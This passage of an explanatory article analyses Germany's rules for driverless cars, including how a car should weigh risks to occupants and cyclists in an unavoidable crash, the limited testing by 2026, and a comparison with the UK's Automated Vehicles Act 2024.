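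The rule also applies only when lives are at stake. If the occupants and the people outside the car both risk a broken leg, a manufacturer could give its customers' safety extra weight without clearly breaking the rule. That is a large gap, since most injury crashes aren't fatal. The ordinance gives the highest priority to the safety of road users, third parties and occupants, but it doesn't rank the three groups.

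### Two options with unequal risks

Suppose a lorry drifts into the path of a driverless car with one occupant. If the car brakes in its lane, the occupant has a 4% risk of death. If it swerves into the cycle lane, the occupant's risk falls to 0.5%, but a cyclist faces a risk of 3% in one version and 10% in another. These numbers are invented.

| How the car weighs the two people | Cyclist's risk is 3% | Cyclist's risk is 10% |
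|---|---|---|
| The occupant counts three times as much | Swerve | Swerve |
| Both count equally | Swerve | Brake |
| The car never endangers someone outside to save its occupant | Brake | Brake |

The ordinance rules out the first row. With a weight of three on the occupant, the car would swerve even when that raised the total risk of death from 4% to 10.5%.

Choosing between the other two is harder. The duty to reduce harm supports equal weights, since swerving lowers the total risk from 4% to 3.5% in the first version. Counting two people equally also ranks neither below the other. But the ordinance requires a car to swerve only when this endangers nobody, and it gives braking priority over a swerve that would no longer succeed. The commission's rule about people who take no part in creating the risk also counts against equal weights, although it is debatable whether a cyclist on the same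 road is one of those people.

Equal weights seem the more natural reading of the words "must not rank below". A cautious manufacturer might still choose to brake, because a car that stayed in its lane would be easier to defend than one that drove into a cyclist based on a half-point difference between two estimates. Some occupants would die as a result. If such cases were as common as in this example, there would be one additional death in every 200.

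The ordinance requires the car to weigh risks to avoid collisions, so, like the Munich planner, it leaves out the risk to a patient waiting for an ambulance. The separate duty to make way for emergency vehicles covers some cases where a car delays responders, but not a car parked on a fire hose.

### Little experience by 2026

The law was meant to move driverless cars from testing into regular service, according to the federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*. Nearly five years later, on 27 April 2026, the KBA told parliament's research service that no vehicle in Germany had an operating permit for driverless use. It had approved about 250 vehicles for tests, some of which still rely on a driver to take over. About 15 projects were testing automated buses and shuttles, though one of them, in Friedrichshafen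 and Mannheim, had ended in early 2026 after 58 months. Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen aimed to put robotaxis into service in Germany during 2026.

The tests can't show whether remote supervision works, because the ordinance requires the technical supervisor to be on site when driverless functions are tested. A supervisor standing beside a shuttle doesn't have to handle a queue of requests or a failing phone connection.

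Industry groups blame several parts of the regulations. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages conclude that the main obstacle is the lack of common international rules, which keeps manufacturers from selling the same car in enough countries. EU approval for driverless cars is limited to small series of up to 1,500 vehicles a year. Companies also told researchers at the Fraunhofer institute that the qualifications required of supervisors were too high. Mercedes-Benz and BMW cited high costs and weak demand when they announced early in 2026 that they were dropping systems that drive themselves but need a driver to take over.

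Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from the digital industry's association, proposes allowing a company to serve as technical supervisor. This has some appeal because no individual can be on duty day and night. In 2021, however, the Bundesrat warned that an injured person might struggle to find out which employee of a service company had been responsible at the time, and it wanted keepers to store the supervisor's name. Making the company responsible and having it record who was on duty for each car could meet both concerns.

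### The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives companies the role that German law gives a named engineer. A company known as the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for how the vehicle drives. If the vehicle carries a "user-in-charge", who must be able to take over, that person is immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. On journeys without one, a licensed operator is responsible for overseeing the vehicle.

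The British government must write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads in Great Britain to become safer overall. That standard is higher than the average driver's, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Germany's ordinance calls for tests that can show a car is safer than vehicles with human drivers, without specifying how good those drivers are. The British Act has no counterpart to the German rule on unavoidable harm in section 1e, so any guidance on whom a car should protect would have to come from the principles. A careful and competent driver moves aside for an ambulance, so regulators could use the standard against cars that obstruct one.

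The Act adapts police powers to stop vehicles so that they apply to a car with no driver, and it lets police seize and detain such cars in some circumstances. The Act became law in May 2024, but most of it depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government said it would allow small pilots of taxi-like and bus-like services from spring 2026 and bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.
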